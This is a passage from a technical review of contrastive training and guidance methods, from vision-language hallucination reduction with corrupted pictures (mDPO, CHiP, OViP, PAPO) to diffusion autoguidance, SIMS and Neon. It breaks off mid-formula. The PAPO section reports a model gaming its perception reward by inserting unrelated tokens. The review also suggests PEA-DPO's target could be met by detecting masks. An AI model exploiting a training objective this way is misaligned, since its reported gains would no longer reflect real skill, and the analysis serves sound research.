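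LLaVA produces these noisy answers by predicting the most likely token at each position, given the noisy picture and the preferred answer up to that point. The result mostly copies the preferred answer, but differs where the noise changes the prediction. In one example, the picture shows a knife and a plate. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate" after "knife and", presumably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. With heavy noise, the most likely word is "pixel", which describes the damage, so the amount of noise has to stay moderate.

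POVID's loss combines both kinds of comparison:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log c(y \mid m) - \beta_1 \log c(y_{t} \mid m) - \beta_2 \log c(\tilde y \mid \tilde m)\big)
$$

where *y_t* is GPT-4V's altered answer. The last term scores the noisy answer against the *noisy* picture, whereas Zhu and colleagues scored theirs against the clean one. Wherever the noisy answer repeats the preferred one, the loss therefore raises a token for the clean picture and lowers the same token for the noisy one, as the picture loss does. Where the answers differ, the model can lower the last term by changing only what it writes about noisy pictures. Any benefit for clean pictures has to come from the weights that both cases share.

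In POVID's ablation, the share of captions with a hallucinated object was 66.8 per cent before training, 50.4 with only the noisy answers, 39.6 with only GPT-4V's and 31.8 with both. But training with only the noisy answers slightly lowered accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions, from 85.9 to 85.2 per cent. No run trained the model simply to imitate the preferred answers, so the ablation can't show how much the rejected ones contributed. The full method also made less difference in another evaluation, quoted by Wang and colleagues. On Object HalBench, which checks the objects mentioned in picture descriptions, it lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination only from 53.6 to 48.1 per cent.

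Deng and colleagues did run the missing control for STIC, the method that produced the skier descriptions. For each of 6,000 unlabelled photographs, the rejected description comes with equal probability from a damaged picture or from a prompt that encourages the model to describe imaginary objects. The damaged pictures have lower resolution or altered colours, and in one example the skier's blue and yellow jacket becomes purple. STIC also adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred description.

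A later stage fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions with its own descriptions added to the prompts. The whole procedure improved LLaVA-1.6 by an average of 4.0 per cent on seven tests. Training on the preferred descriptions alone gave results 2.5 per cent lower on three of the tests, so the rejected descriptions helped. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the damaged pictures from that of the misleading prompts.

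### One answer, two pictures

mDPO adds the picture loss to ordinary DPO. It also adds an *anchor*, a term that rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely than it was at the start. The spoiled picture is a random crop, and Bunny's results were as follows.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Descriptions with a hallucination, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
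| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO with the picture loss | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions with a false premise about the picture, one of the benchmark's eight question types. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model that answers from the question alone will accept the premise, so using the picture more should help most with these questions. However, the benchmark has only about a dozen of them.

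*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same picture loss with noise instead of crops. It also gives extra weight to the parts of an answer that human editors had corrected, and compares the two answers token by token. For LLaVA-1.6, the share of descriptions with a hallucination was 14.1 per cent before training, 11.0 with DPO and 4.9 with CHiP. Without the picture loss, the share with CHiP was 9.2 per cent.

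Some of these improvements come from descriptions that mention fewer objects. AMBER, another hallucination test, also measures *coverage*, the share of a picture's objects that a description mentions. mDPO lowered Bunny's coverage from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent, and CHiP lowered LLaVA-1.6's from 61.0 to 57.8.

### Which damage works best?

Several groups have kept their method fixed and varied only how they corrupt the picture. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes 30 copies of each picture, each with a random 9 per cent covered, and keeps the copy that CLIP, an image-recognition model, rates as least similar to the original. The aim is to hide the most important detail. But the selection doesn't use the question, so the hidden detail is the one that most affects CLIP's summary of the picture, and it may be irrelevant to the answer.

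The table shows hallucination rates, so lower is better. The mDPO and CHiP rates are percentages of descriptions in Object HalBench, while the PEA-DPO rates are percentages of the objects mentioned in AMBER, so the columns can't be compared.

| Spoiled picture | mDPO | CHiP | PEA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture loss | 40.3 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Moderate noise | | 4.9 | |
| Random crop | 27.0 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
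| Key detail covered | | | 1.9 |
| Random blocks covered | | | 2.8 |
| Rotation | | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| All black | | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated picture | 40.7 | 10.9 | |

An unrelated picture gave no benefit for mDPO or CHiP, and a black picture gave almost none for CHiP or PEA-DPO. Crops helped in all three columns. The mDPO figure is for crops of up to 20 per cent, and crops of 20 to 50 per cent gave 33.7. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentage is the part kept or removed, but it describes the smaller crops as lacking enough visual information, which suggests it is the part kept.

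On MMHal-Bench, the kinds of damage rank in a different order for PEA-DPO. Covering the key detail still scored highest, at 3.03, but black pictures came next at 2.90, ahead of crops at 2.69, random blocks at 2.64 and rotation at 2.47. Training without any picture loss scored 2.81, better than three of the five kinds of damage. The benchmark has only 96 questions and one grader, so small differences mean little. The random blocks also covered 30 per cent of the picture, while the masks over the key detail covered only 9 per cent, so the result doesn't establish that what is covered matters more than how much.

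PEA-DPO's training target also probably teaches the model, in part, to detect damage. Feng and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that penalises the model until the answer's average log-probability per token is 4.5 higher with the clean picture than with the masked one. To meet that target, a typical token in the answer would have to become 90 times less likely when 9 per cent of the picture is masked. But words such as "the" and "is" follow from grammar whatever the picture shows. A model could hardly reach the target by getting better at interpreting pictures, but it could approach it by giving the answer a low probability whenever it detects a mask.

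These comparisons don't directly test whether a model has learned to look for evidence or only to detect damage. A direct test would be to damage a part of the picture that is irrelevant to the question. A model that looks for evidence should keep its answer, while one that only detects damage should become less sure.

### Too little damage and too much

Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of noise. Results were best after 500 steps of gradually added noise, and worse with less or more.

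If the damage is slight, the model processes the two pictures in nearly the same way, so the gradient is close to zero, as it is for two near-identical answers. The label can also be wrong. If the question is about a dog and the crop removes only some sky, the answer is still correct for the cropped picture, but the loss penalises the model for giving it.

Heavily corrupting an image makes the pair too easy to separate. The loss starts at 0.69 even for a model that already distinguishes the two pictures perfectly. The model can lower it by making its answers depend more on any visible difference, such as whether there is a scene at all, without having to distinguish a fork from a plate. Once the model separates the two by a wide margin, the gradient shrinks and the model learns little more from the pair.

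*AdaViP* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that easy pairs can badly harm training. The method uses a chain of vision models to find the objects in a picture, erase each one in turn and fill in the background. The rejected picture, such as a park scene without its frisbee, is the one that least matches the preferred answer. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 73.9 per cent before training and 64.8 per cent after ordinary DPO. Adding the picture loss with equal weight reduced it to 51.8 per cent.

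Lu and colleagues explain that the model separated the pictures much faster than the answers, so the picture pairs dominated the early updates. Their remedy puts the rejected answer and the rejected picture into one comparison and weights each by how competitive it still is. If *r̂* is β times the logarithm of *c*, the rejected picture gets the weight

$$
\omega_{\text{picture}} = \sigma(\hat r_{\text{picture}} - \hat r_{\text{answer}})
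$$

and the rejected answer gets the rest. When the rejected picture's *r̂* is 3 below the rejected answer's, its weight is only about 5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 79.9 with this rule. Equal weights aren't always harmful, since mDPO and CHiP both use them successfully, but a picture pair evidently doesn't help just because it hides something important.

### A picture of the model's own mistake

A corrupted picture can look undamaged. In *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 writes 16 answers to a question, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. The language model then uses a good answer and a bad one to write a description of a scene in which the bad answer would be true, and an image generator draws it. For example, if LLaVA said there were two bats in a picture that has none, the generated picture might show two bats. LLaVA is trained to assign the good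 answer a higher probability given the original picture than given the generated one.

With generated pictures, the model can't rely on noticing noise or missing patches, but it could still learn to distinguish them from photographs. Liu and colleagues combined the improvements on five hallucination tests into one index. Training with pictures generated from the model's current mistakes scored 10.9, compared with 9.8 for random crops and 9.2 for pictures prepared before training. The advantage over random crops is small for a method that needs an image generator running during training.

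Their ablation gives clearer support for comparing pictures. In a shorter training run from the original model, the full method scored 4.3 on the index. It scored 4.2 without the answer loss and −2.3 without the picture loss. Adding mDPO's anchor made results worse, contrary to the finding with Bunny.

OViP also avoids much of the loss in coverage. In Liu and colleagues' tests on AMBER, mDPO cut the share of hallucinated objects from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent but also lowered coverage from 50.0 to 48.6. OViP cut hallucination to 4.0 per cent and raised coverage to 51.1.

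### Good and bad prompts

For a text model, the corrupted input can be an instruction to behave badly. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives one model two versions of each prompt, one encouraging it to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the other encouraging it to violate that principle. The answer to the first is labelled as chosen and the answer to the second as rejected, without anyone reading either. These pairs are used to train a preference model, which is then used to train the original model with reinforcement learning.

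In the usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes two answers to the *same* prompt and a model judges which is better. The two answers are often about equally good, which makes the judgement unreliable. Contrasting prompts increase the difference in quality, so the label is more often right. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under each prompt. If the good prompt raises average quality by 2, its answer is better in 92 per cent of pairs. If it raises average quality by only 1, that falls to 76 per cent.

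Yang and colleagues report that RLCD had better results than RLAIF on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, whether a 7- or 30-billion-parameter model generated the pairs. RLCD also beat context distillation, which trains a model to give its well-prompted answers without the prompt. Contrasting good answers with bad ones therefore seems to help more than only imitating the good ones.

Labeling the answers in each pair by their prompts is still only a guess about which is better. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that a model may misunderstand the instructions, and that random sampling can make the answer to the good prompt worse than the answer to the bad one. Its method generates answers with the two prompts, uses the same prompts to score them, and then trains with DPO. Scoring can catch pairs in which the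 bad prompt failed to produce a bad answer. But the same model writes and scores the answers, so it may miss its own mistakes.

### Rewarding answers that depend on the picture

Reinforcement learning can use the same contrast without any rejected answers. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) began by examining 200 errors from a vision-language model trained with GRPO, and found that misreading the picture caused 67 per cent of them. In GRPO, a model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

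Their method, PAPO, hides a random 60 per cent of the picture's patches and measures how much the model's predictions for its own solution change. It adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions to the training objective:

$$
J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o \mid m, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o \mid \tilde m, x)\big]
$$

Here *o* is the solution and γ sets the strength of the new term. Training *maximises* this objective, so the model scores higher when its predictions depend on the hidden patches. The new term applies to every token of every solution, including wrong ones, and only the GRPO reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

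The table shows average accuracy over nine scores, mostly in mathematics. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model and base method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

Wang and colleagues describe these as relative gains of 4.4 to 17.5 per cent, but the largest is measured against a DAPO run that collapsed during training. The others are between 2 and 3 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, about 60 per cent of the total gain came from an object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8. That test depends heavily on the picture, so a large gain there fits the method's purpose. Perception errors also fell by 30.5 per cent in a manual check.

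A simpler change improved the larger model nearly as much. GRPO normally penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and removing this penalty raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 61.3 without PAPO. With the penalty removed, adding PAPO raised that average only to 61.5, but it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 50.2 to 53.2.

### How the perception term goes wrong

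The divergence has no upper limit, and the model can increase it without perceiving images better. It can make worse predictions when patches are missing, or write tokens that depend on the picture but have nothing to do with the problem. With γ at 0.02 and no safeguard, the 7-billion-parameter model started putting unrelated tokens into its reasoning and its reward collapsed. With γ at 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.4.

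Wang and colleagues call this hacking, but the divergence drops sharply during the collapse, so the model doesn't keep exploiting the term. Black pictures made training collapse sooner and gave smaller gains when it stayed stable. Covering the most prominent objects also worked less well than covering random patches. PEA-DPO's apparently conflicting result may be due to its small masks, which leave most of the scene visible, whereas a mask at a ratio of 60 per cent can hide every important object at once.

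Before a collapse, the model's predictions became more random for both clean and masked pictures. The repair therefore penalises high entropy in both. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this prevented the collapse and gave the average of 61.7. Penalising only the clean predictions also prevented it, with an average of 61.1. Penalising only the masked predictions delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so growing randomness in predictions for clean pictures seems to be the more serious problem.

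However, low entropy doesn't rule out damage detection. A model that confidently gives one answer for the clean picture and a different one whenever it detects a mask would satisfy both penalties and still produce a large divergence.

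## Why does an image generator improve when steered away from a worse version of itself?

A worse version of an image generator tends to make the same mistakes as the original, but more strongly. Steering away from the worse version's predictions therefore corrects some of the generator's errors. This works well when the worse version is smaller or has had less training. Damaging a finished network on purpose usually adds errors that the original doesn't have, and steering away from those has brought little or no benefit to image generators. Developers can also build the correction into the generator, for example by training a copy on the generator's own images and then moving the generator's weights in the opposite direction.

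### Guidance during generation

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a few dozen steps. Developers train its network, the denoiser, to predict real images from copies with added noise. Researchers usually judge the generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts thousands of generated and real images into lists of features, and FID measures how much the two sets of features differ in their averages and spread. A lower FID is better, and both broken images and a lack of variety raise it.

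Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, introduced *autoguidance*. At each step, a strong and a weak denoiser both predict the clean image from the same noisy image *x*, with the same noise level σ and the same label *c*, such as "mushroom". The sampler then uses

$$
D_w(x;\sigma,c) = D_{\text{strong}}(x;\sigma,c) + (w-1)\,\big[D_{\text{strong}}(x;\sigma,c) - D_{\text{weak}}(x;\sigma,c)\big]
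$$

When *w* is 1, the weak model has no influence, and raising *w* above 1 moves the result past the strong model's prediction, away from the weak model's. This is the gentler formula for contrastive decoding, with predicted images in place of logits and *w* − 1 in place of β.

The usual method, *classifier-free guidance*, has the same form, but its weak prediction comes from a network that doesn't receive the label. This guidance makes images look better and match their labels more closely, but reduces their variety. Karras and colleagues argue that part of the improvement in quality has little to do with the label. Generating without a label is harder, and networks do it much worse. Their small model has an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. Autoguidance gives both models the label, so they differ mainly in quality.

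### Why the weaker model spreads too widely

Training penalises a model heavily for giving a real image almost no probability, but much less for giving some probability to images that could never exist. A model that can't learn the exact boundary between the two therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some of the images it generates are strange or broken. A weaker model has the same problem in the same places, but spreads its probability even more widely.

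In terms of probabilities, the formula favours images according to

$$
p_w(x) \propto p_{\text{strong}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{w-1}
$$

Far from the real images, the weak model's probability falls more slowly than the strong model's, so the ratio is low and guidance pushes the sample back. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the strong model has learned 1.2 and the weak one 1.5. The guided distribution is then also a bell curve, and its standard deviation *s* satisfies

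$$
\frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{w}{1.2^2} - \frac{w-1}{1.5^2}
$$

At a weight of about 2.2, *s* is 1 and the error disappears. At a weight of 3, *s* is 0.91, so the samples vary too little. Real generators match this formula only approximately, because applying guidance at every noise level isn't equivalent to sampling from *p_w*.

Karras and colleagues illustrated the effect with points on a plane instead of images. The real points lie along the thin branches of a fractal shape with two classes, much as plausible images occupy a narrow part of all possible images. A small denoiser left many points in the gaps between branches. Classifier-free guidance removed these stray points but also emptied whole branches. Exaggerating the denoiser's own steps left the outer branches empty. Autoguidance, using an even smaller denoiser with less training, pulled the points towards the branches without systematically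 losing any of them.

### How much the weak copy helps

In the main experiments, the models generated 512-by-512-pixel images for the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The weak copy was one size smaller than the small main model and received a sixteenth as much training, so it added only 3.6 per cent to the compute needed for training.

| Guidance of the small model | FID |
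|---|---|
| None | 2.56 |
| Classifier-free | 2.23 |
| Classifier-free, at some noise levels only | 1.68 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 |
| Autoguidance, weak copy with less training only | 1.51 |
| Autoguidance, weak copy with less capacity only | 2.13 |

Reducing only the weak copy's training gave 86 per cent of the full improvement, and reducing only its capacity gave 35 per cent. This resembles the result for language models, where an early checkpoint was a better weak copy than a finished model of the same size. The amount of training didn't have to be exact. A thirty-second of the main model's training worked almost as well as a sixteenth, and an eighth was slightly worse.

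Autoguidance also improved the largest model's FID from 1.91 to 1.25. Without labels, where classifier-free guidance isn't possible, it improved the small model's from 11.67 to 3.86. Karras and colleagues searched for the best guidance weight in each case and tuned the length of training over which each model's weights were averaged. Using the same averaging length for both models raised the small model's FID from 1.34 to 1.53, so some of the gain depends on careful tuning.

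### Matched and mismatched damage

If autoguidance works because the two models share errors, it should fail when their errors differ. Karras and colleagues tested this by damaging one well-trained generator in controlled ways. They used the undamaged network's FID of 2.56 as the baseline for measuring how much of the damage guidance could repair.

In the first test, the strong model had 5 per cent dropout and the weak one had 10 per cent. In the second, extra noise in the input raised the noise level by 10 per cent for the strong model and 20 per cent for the weak one.

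| Damage to both models | FID of the strong model | FID of the weak model | Best FID with guidance | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Input noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

Guidance repaired almost all the damage when both models had dropout or both had input noise. It didn't help at all when one had dropout and the other had input noise, regardless of which model had which. The best guidance weight was then 1, which switches guidance off.

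The best weights suggest a simple explanation. Suppose that the lighter damage shifts a prediction by some amount *e* and that twice the damage shifts it by 2*e*. If *D* is the undamaged prediction, a weight of 2 gives

$$
2(D+e) - (D+2e) = D
$$

and the error cancels exactly. The measured weights of 2.00 and 2.25 are close to this. If the weak model has a different error *f* instead, the result is *D* + 2*e* − *f*, which doubles the strong model's error and adds a new one.

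Guidance also improved the damaged model's FID only to the undamaged model's level. It removed the errors that Karras and colleagues had added, but it didn't noticeably reduce the ones the network already had. A copy weakened by artificial damage should therefore be of little use to a network without that damage, and they found that such copies "did not work at all" when the main model was intact.

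The result for quantization is harder to explain. When the main model was already quantized, a more coarsely quantized copy still made a poor guide, although both seem to have the same kind of damage. Rounding to fewer digits may produce different errors rather than larger versions of the same ones. Training the weak copy on less data didn't help either.

### Does dropout work after all?

A copy weakened by dropout would be convenient because it needs no second model. Gu and Hou (2025), in *In-situ Autoguidance*, run the same network twice at each step, once normally and once with dropout, and steer away from the dropout prediction. They argue that dropout is the ideal way to weaken the network because both predictions come from the same weights, so the weaker one must have the same limitations to a greater degree.

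Gu and Hou's results don't support this. With 10 per cent dropout, the small ImageNet model scored an FID of 2.57, against 2.56 without guidance. On FD-DINOv2, a similar measure based on a different recognition network, the score worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. That comparison may overstate the decline, because the baseline figures came from Karras and colleagues, who tuned the model separately for each measure, whereas Gu and Hou scored a single set of images on both. Guidance left the FID essentially unchanged, and its second pass nearly doubles the work of generating an image, though Gu and Hou describe the result as a strong baseline for guidance with no extra overhead.

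The two papers' findings are therefore consistent. Dropout makes a useful weak copy of a network that dropout has already degraded, but it did not improve the FID of a network without that problem. A weakened copy that shares a network's weights doesn't necessarily share its errors, because switching off random parts of the network can cause mistakes that the intact network never makes.

Gu and Hou's test doesn't rule out a small benefit. Their formula counts the guidance weight from 0 instead of 1, so the weight of 2 they chose equals 3 in the formula above. They searched only from 2 to 4 on the scale used above, and weaker guidance might have done better. Dropout guidance also removed stray points in their version of the fractal example, though they judged this only from a plot.

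### Early checkpoints for language diffusion

Some language models also use diffusion, generating a whole passage at once from noise instead of one token at a time. In *continuous* language diffusion, the intermediate states are lists of ordinary numbers, as they are for images, so autoguidance applies directly. But Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, knew of no earlier work in which it had succeeded with an ordinary checkpoint as the weak copy.

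They found that the checkpoints had probably been taken too late in training. Early in training, these language models repeat the same phrases. The variety of their words then rises steeply, and after that the text improves slowly. In two models, checkpoints from before the steep rise worked as weak copies, while every later one made the guided text collapse. For an image model trained for 100,000 steps, a checkpoint from step 30,000 would be a reasonable choice, but in these language models the same point comes well after the rise.

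Dilip and colleagues suggest that guidance works by pulling the text away from the repetitive state. Repetition would then be the same shared error that contrastive decoding corrects in ordinary language models. This doesn't explain why later checkpoints do harm instead of just failing to help, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear why guidance works.

One method doesn't need an old checkpoint. It trains a small network, called a probe, to predict the finished text from the strong model's early layers, and uses this poor prediction in place of a weak model's. The probe takes about 2 per cent of the model's computation. Quality was measured by the perplexity that GPT-2 gives to the generated text. Among texts with equally varied vocabulary, the probe lowered perplexity from 38 to 23 for the largest model of one family.

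A probe placed after the strong model's first layer worked well as a guide, while a separately trained one-layer model barely worked. Both networks are very shallow, but only the probe builds on the strong model's own features. A dropout copy slightly improved one of the language models, but the probe gave better results with less computation.

### Shallow predictions and missing representations

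A shallow prediction can also be too good to serve as the weak one. *Internal Guidance* attaches an extra output to a middle layer of an image generator, trains it to predict the image, and steers the generator away from that prediction. This had worked in generators that operate on compressed images, but when *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) applied a version of it to a generator that works directly on pixels, the FID rose from 4.56 to 5.22 (lower is better).

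The extra output's loss was only 4 per cent higher than the final output's. Pan and colleagues suspect that this small difference was mostly in fine detail, so amplifying it did not improve the objects or the layout. Training a middle layer to predict pixels also made its features less distinct between parts of the picture, which may have harmed the generator directly.

Their alternative divides the generator into an encoder, which summarises the noisy image, and a decoder, which uses the summary to produce the clean one. The weak prediction comes from the decoder without the summary. The method applies the contrast during training, by changing the target:

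$$
v_{\text{target}} = v + (s-1)\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})
$$

Here *v* is the normal training target, the direction from noise to image, and the other two terms are the decoder's current predictions with and without the summary. As the prediction moves towards the full target, the target moves further away. If training converges, the summary's effect on the prediction ends up 1/(2 − *s*) times as large as it would otherwise be, or about 1.67 times when *s* is 1.4. The finished generator then doesn't need to make a second prediction for this method.

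The result depended heavily on the quality of the summary. To improve it, Pan and colleagues used a narrow bottleneck, which forces the encoder to produce a concise summary, and alignment, which trains an encoder layer to match the features of an existing vision network.

| Generator | FID without this guidance | FID with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck only | 4.71 | 8.99 |
| Alignment only | 4.17 | 7.85 |
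| Both | 3.79 | 3.28 |

Guidance amplifies whatever the summary contributes, so a poor summary makes the images worse. When Pan and colleagues applied guidance to very noisy inputs, from which the encoder can't extract a reliable summary, the FID worsened from 3.28 to 5.28.

However, the weak prediction lacks the class label as well as the visual summary, because the decoder receives the label only through the summary. The contrast therefore resembles classifier-free guidance as much as autoguidance. All the generators in the table also used ordinary classifier-free guidance at its best strength, so the improvement goes beyond what that method could achieve alone. But the Inception Score, which is higher for clearly recognisable images, fell from 302 to 264.

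### A robot that steers away from the past

Diffusion models can plan short sequences of robot movements from camera images and other observations. *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (Lee et al., 2025) compared several ways to weaken a copy of such a model for guidance. Adding random noise to the copy's observation gave worse results than using no guidance. An undertrained checkpoint helped, as expected from autoguidance, and giving the same model a slightly older observation helped more.

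The failure with noisy observations is consistent with the experiments on image generators. Random noise probably shifts the planned movement in a different direction each time, so subtracting the noisy prediction adds errors instead of removing them.

The older observation succeeds for a different reason, because it isn't really a lower-quality input. If *ε*(*s_t*) is the model's output for the current observation, then for small time steps

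$$
2\,\varepsilon(s_t) - \varepsilon(s_{t-\Delta t}) \approx \varepsilon(s_{t+\Delta t})
$$

The contrast thus estimates what the model would do a moment later, so a robot reaching for a moving cup would aim slightly ahead of it. In experiments by So and colleagues, stronger guidance worked better when something kept disturbing the objects, which supports this explanation. Their full method, which also adjusts how often the robot replans, raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.82 on a task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target.

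### The part that only changes the colours

Even with a good weak copy, some of the difference between the two models' predictions is unrelated to image quality. Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, guided an image generator with one of its own early checkpoints, and the colours became too intense once the guidance weight exceeded about 2. They split each guidance step into a part that only scales the strong model's prediction up or down and a part that changes its content. The scaling part was 50 to 60 per cent as long as the whole step.

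Removing it allowed weights of 2.5 to 3 before the colours became too strong. With this repair and a second change, which exaggerates what distinguishes the image from a typical member of its class, the FID fell from 1.80 to 1.49. Razavi and colleagues report the two changes together, so the figures don't show how much the repair contributed.

### Learning from a model trained on its own images

A weak copy can also come from *more* training, if the training data are bad enough. Training a generator on its own images usually makes it worse, because the images contain its errors and the next model adds to them. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, use this decline as a guide. Their method, SIMS, has four steps:

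1. Train a base model on real images.
2. Generate a set of synthetic images with it.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the synthetic images alone.
4. Generate new images with both models, steering away from the copy.

The last step uses the same extrapolation as autoguidance, with the fine-tuned copy as the weak model.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested SIMS on the same small ImageNet model that Karras and colleagues used. Fine-tuning the model on 1.5 million of its own images worsened its FID from 2.56 to 6.07, but steering the original model away from this weakened copy improved the original's FID to 1.73. That is a large gain without new real images, though autoguidance reached 1.34. SIMS is also slower than autoguidance because its weak copy is as large as the original.

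The copy must train on enough synthetic images for its difference from the base model to be useful, but with unlimited images it would learn to reproduce the base model exactly, leaving no difference to exploit. Alemohammad and colleagues found that about as many synthetic images as real ones worked well. They also repeated the process for 100 generations and found guidance strengths at which the models didn't deteriorate.

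### Moving the weights the other way

*Neon*, a 2026 method from some of the same researchers, performs the subtraction on the weights. It fine-tunes a copy of the generator on the generator's own images, as SIMS does, and then computes

$$
\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - w\,(\tilde\theta - \theta)
$$

where θ stands for the original weights and θ̃ for the fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, moving them the opposite way changes the predictions by roughly the opposite amount, so the result should resemble SIMS. The developers can then delete the copy, and generation takes no longer than before.

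The theory behind Neon assumes that the generator's samples concentrate too heavily on the most typical images. Fine-tuning the generator on those samples narrows the range further, so reversing the change should widen it. In autoguidance, the weak model spreads its probability too widely, and steering away from it narrows the range. Steering away from a weak copy can therefore correct opposite errors, depending on how the copy goes wrong.

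In *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026) exaggerate the flaws in the synthetic images before fine-tuning Neon's copy on them, aiming to make the copy fail in a more useful way. They work with one-step generators, which turn a list of random numbers *z* directly into an image. A matrix called the Jacobian describes how small changes to a given *z* change the image. Its *singular values*, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, give the strength of each independent kind of change.

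When a generator trains on its own images, the strongest kinds of change become increasingly dominant and visual flaws appear in them. The method produces the same imbalance on purpose, moving a share α of the squared strength from the weaker directions to the strongest:

$$
\tilde\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \alpha\sum_{k\ge 2}\sigma_k^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma_k^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_k^2 \quad (k\ge 2)
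$$

If the squared values are 5, 3 and 2 and α is 0.2, they become 6, 2.4 and 1.6. The method then recomputes the image with the new values. Images that already had visible distortions become more distorted, while the others hardly change.

The table shows FID for five generators trained on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images.

| Generator | Original | Neon | Neon with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
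| IMM | 8.34 | 7.32 | 6.25 |
| MeanFlow, base size | 6.08 | 5.70 | 5.60 |
| MeanFlow, large | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.70 |
| AlphaFlow, base size | 5.55 | 5.36 | 5.16 |
| AlphaFlow, extra large | 2.93 | 2.64 | 2.59 |

Neon improved all five generators, and altering the images improved each one further. The extra gain was large for IMM and at most 0.2 for the others. Batsell and colleagues chose the best settings for each generator, including α. With α fixed at 0.1, altered images still worked better than ordinary ones on four of the five generators, and the difference on the fifth was within the variation between repeated runs.

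Adding random noise of the same size to the images worked less well in a test on MeanFlow, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. The altered images also helped a method like SIMS. For IMM, steering away from a copy trained on ordinary images lowered the FID to 7.59, and using altered images instead lowered it to 6.92.

It is less clear whether the altered images work by widening the range of outputs. For IMM, coverage was 0.021 higher than with ordinary Neon, but recall was 0.007 lower. Both measure variety, and Batsell and colleagues trust coverage more because a few odd images can inflate recall.

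### Training a generator against its frozen copy

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the contrast part of the training loss. A frozen copy of the generator produces fake images, and the generator learns to distinguish them from real ones without a separate detector. It classifies each image only by how much more probable the image is under its own weights than under the copy's. The loss is Goodfellow's self-contrastive objective with the sign reversed, so the generator lowers it by making real images more probable than the copy does and fake ones less probable. After each round, the improved generator can become the next frozen copy.

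Goodfellow's result applies here too, so the fake images contribute nothing on average at the start of a round. The copy becomes the weaker model as the generator improves, so nobody has to damage it.

Direct Discriminative Optimization uses several rounds of training, which Batsell and colleagues say take about 12 per cent of the computation used for the original training. Neon's fine-tuning took less than 1 per cent for each of the five generators. But the extra training also lets the model learn more from real images, which Neon doesn't use, so a better score from Direct Discriminative Optimization wouldn't be due to the contrast alone.

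## When does the difference between two flawed models point towards the right answer?

The difference between two flawed models points towards the right answer when the weaker model makes the same mistakes as the stronger one, but to a greater degree. If both models are wrong by the same amount, the mistake drops out of the difference and the stronger model keeps it. If the weaker model has mistakes of its own, subtracting its predictions adds those mistakes in reverse. Two simple mathematical models, one of subtraction during generation and one of preference training, both give this condition.

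### How errors combine under subtraction

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, compare each model's logits with those of an ideal model trained on far more data. Let *δ*_strong and *δ*_weak be the errors in the two models' logits. With λ for the strength of the subtraction, O'Brien and Lewis's formula gives a logit whose error is

$$
\delta_{\text{CD}} = (1+\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{strong}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{weak}}
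$$

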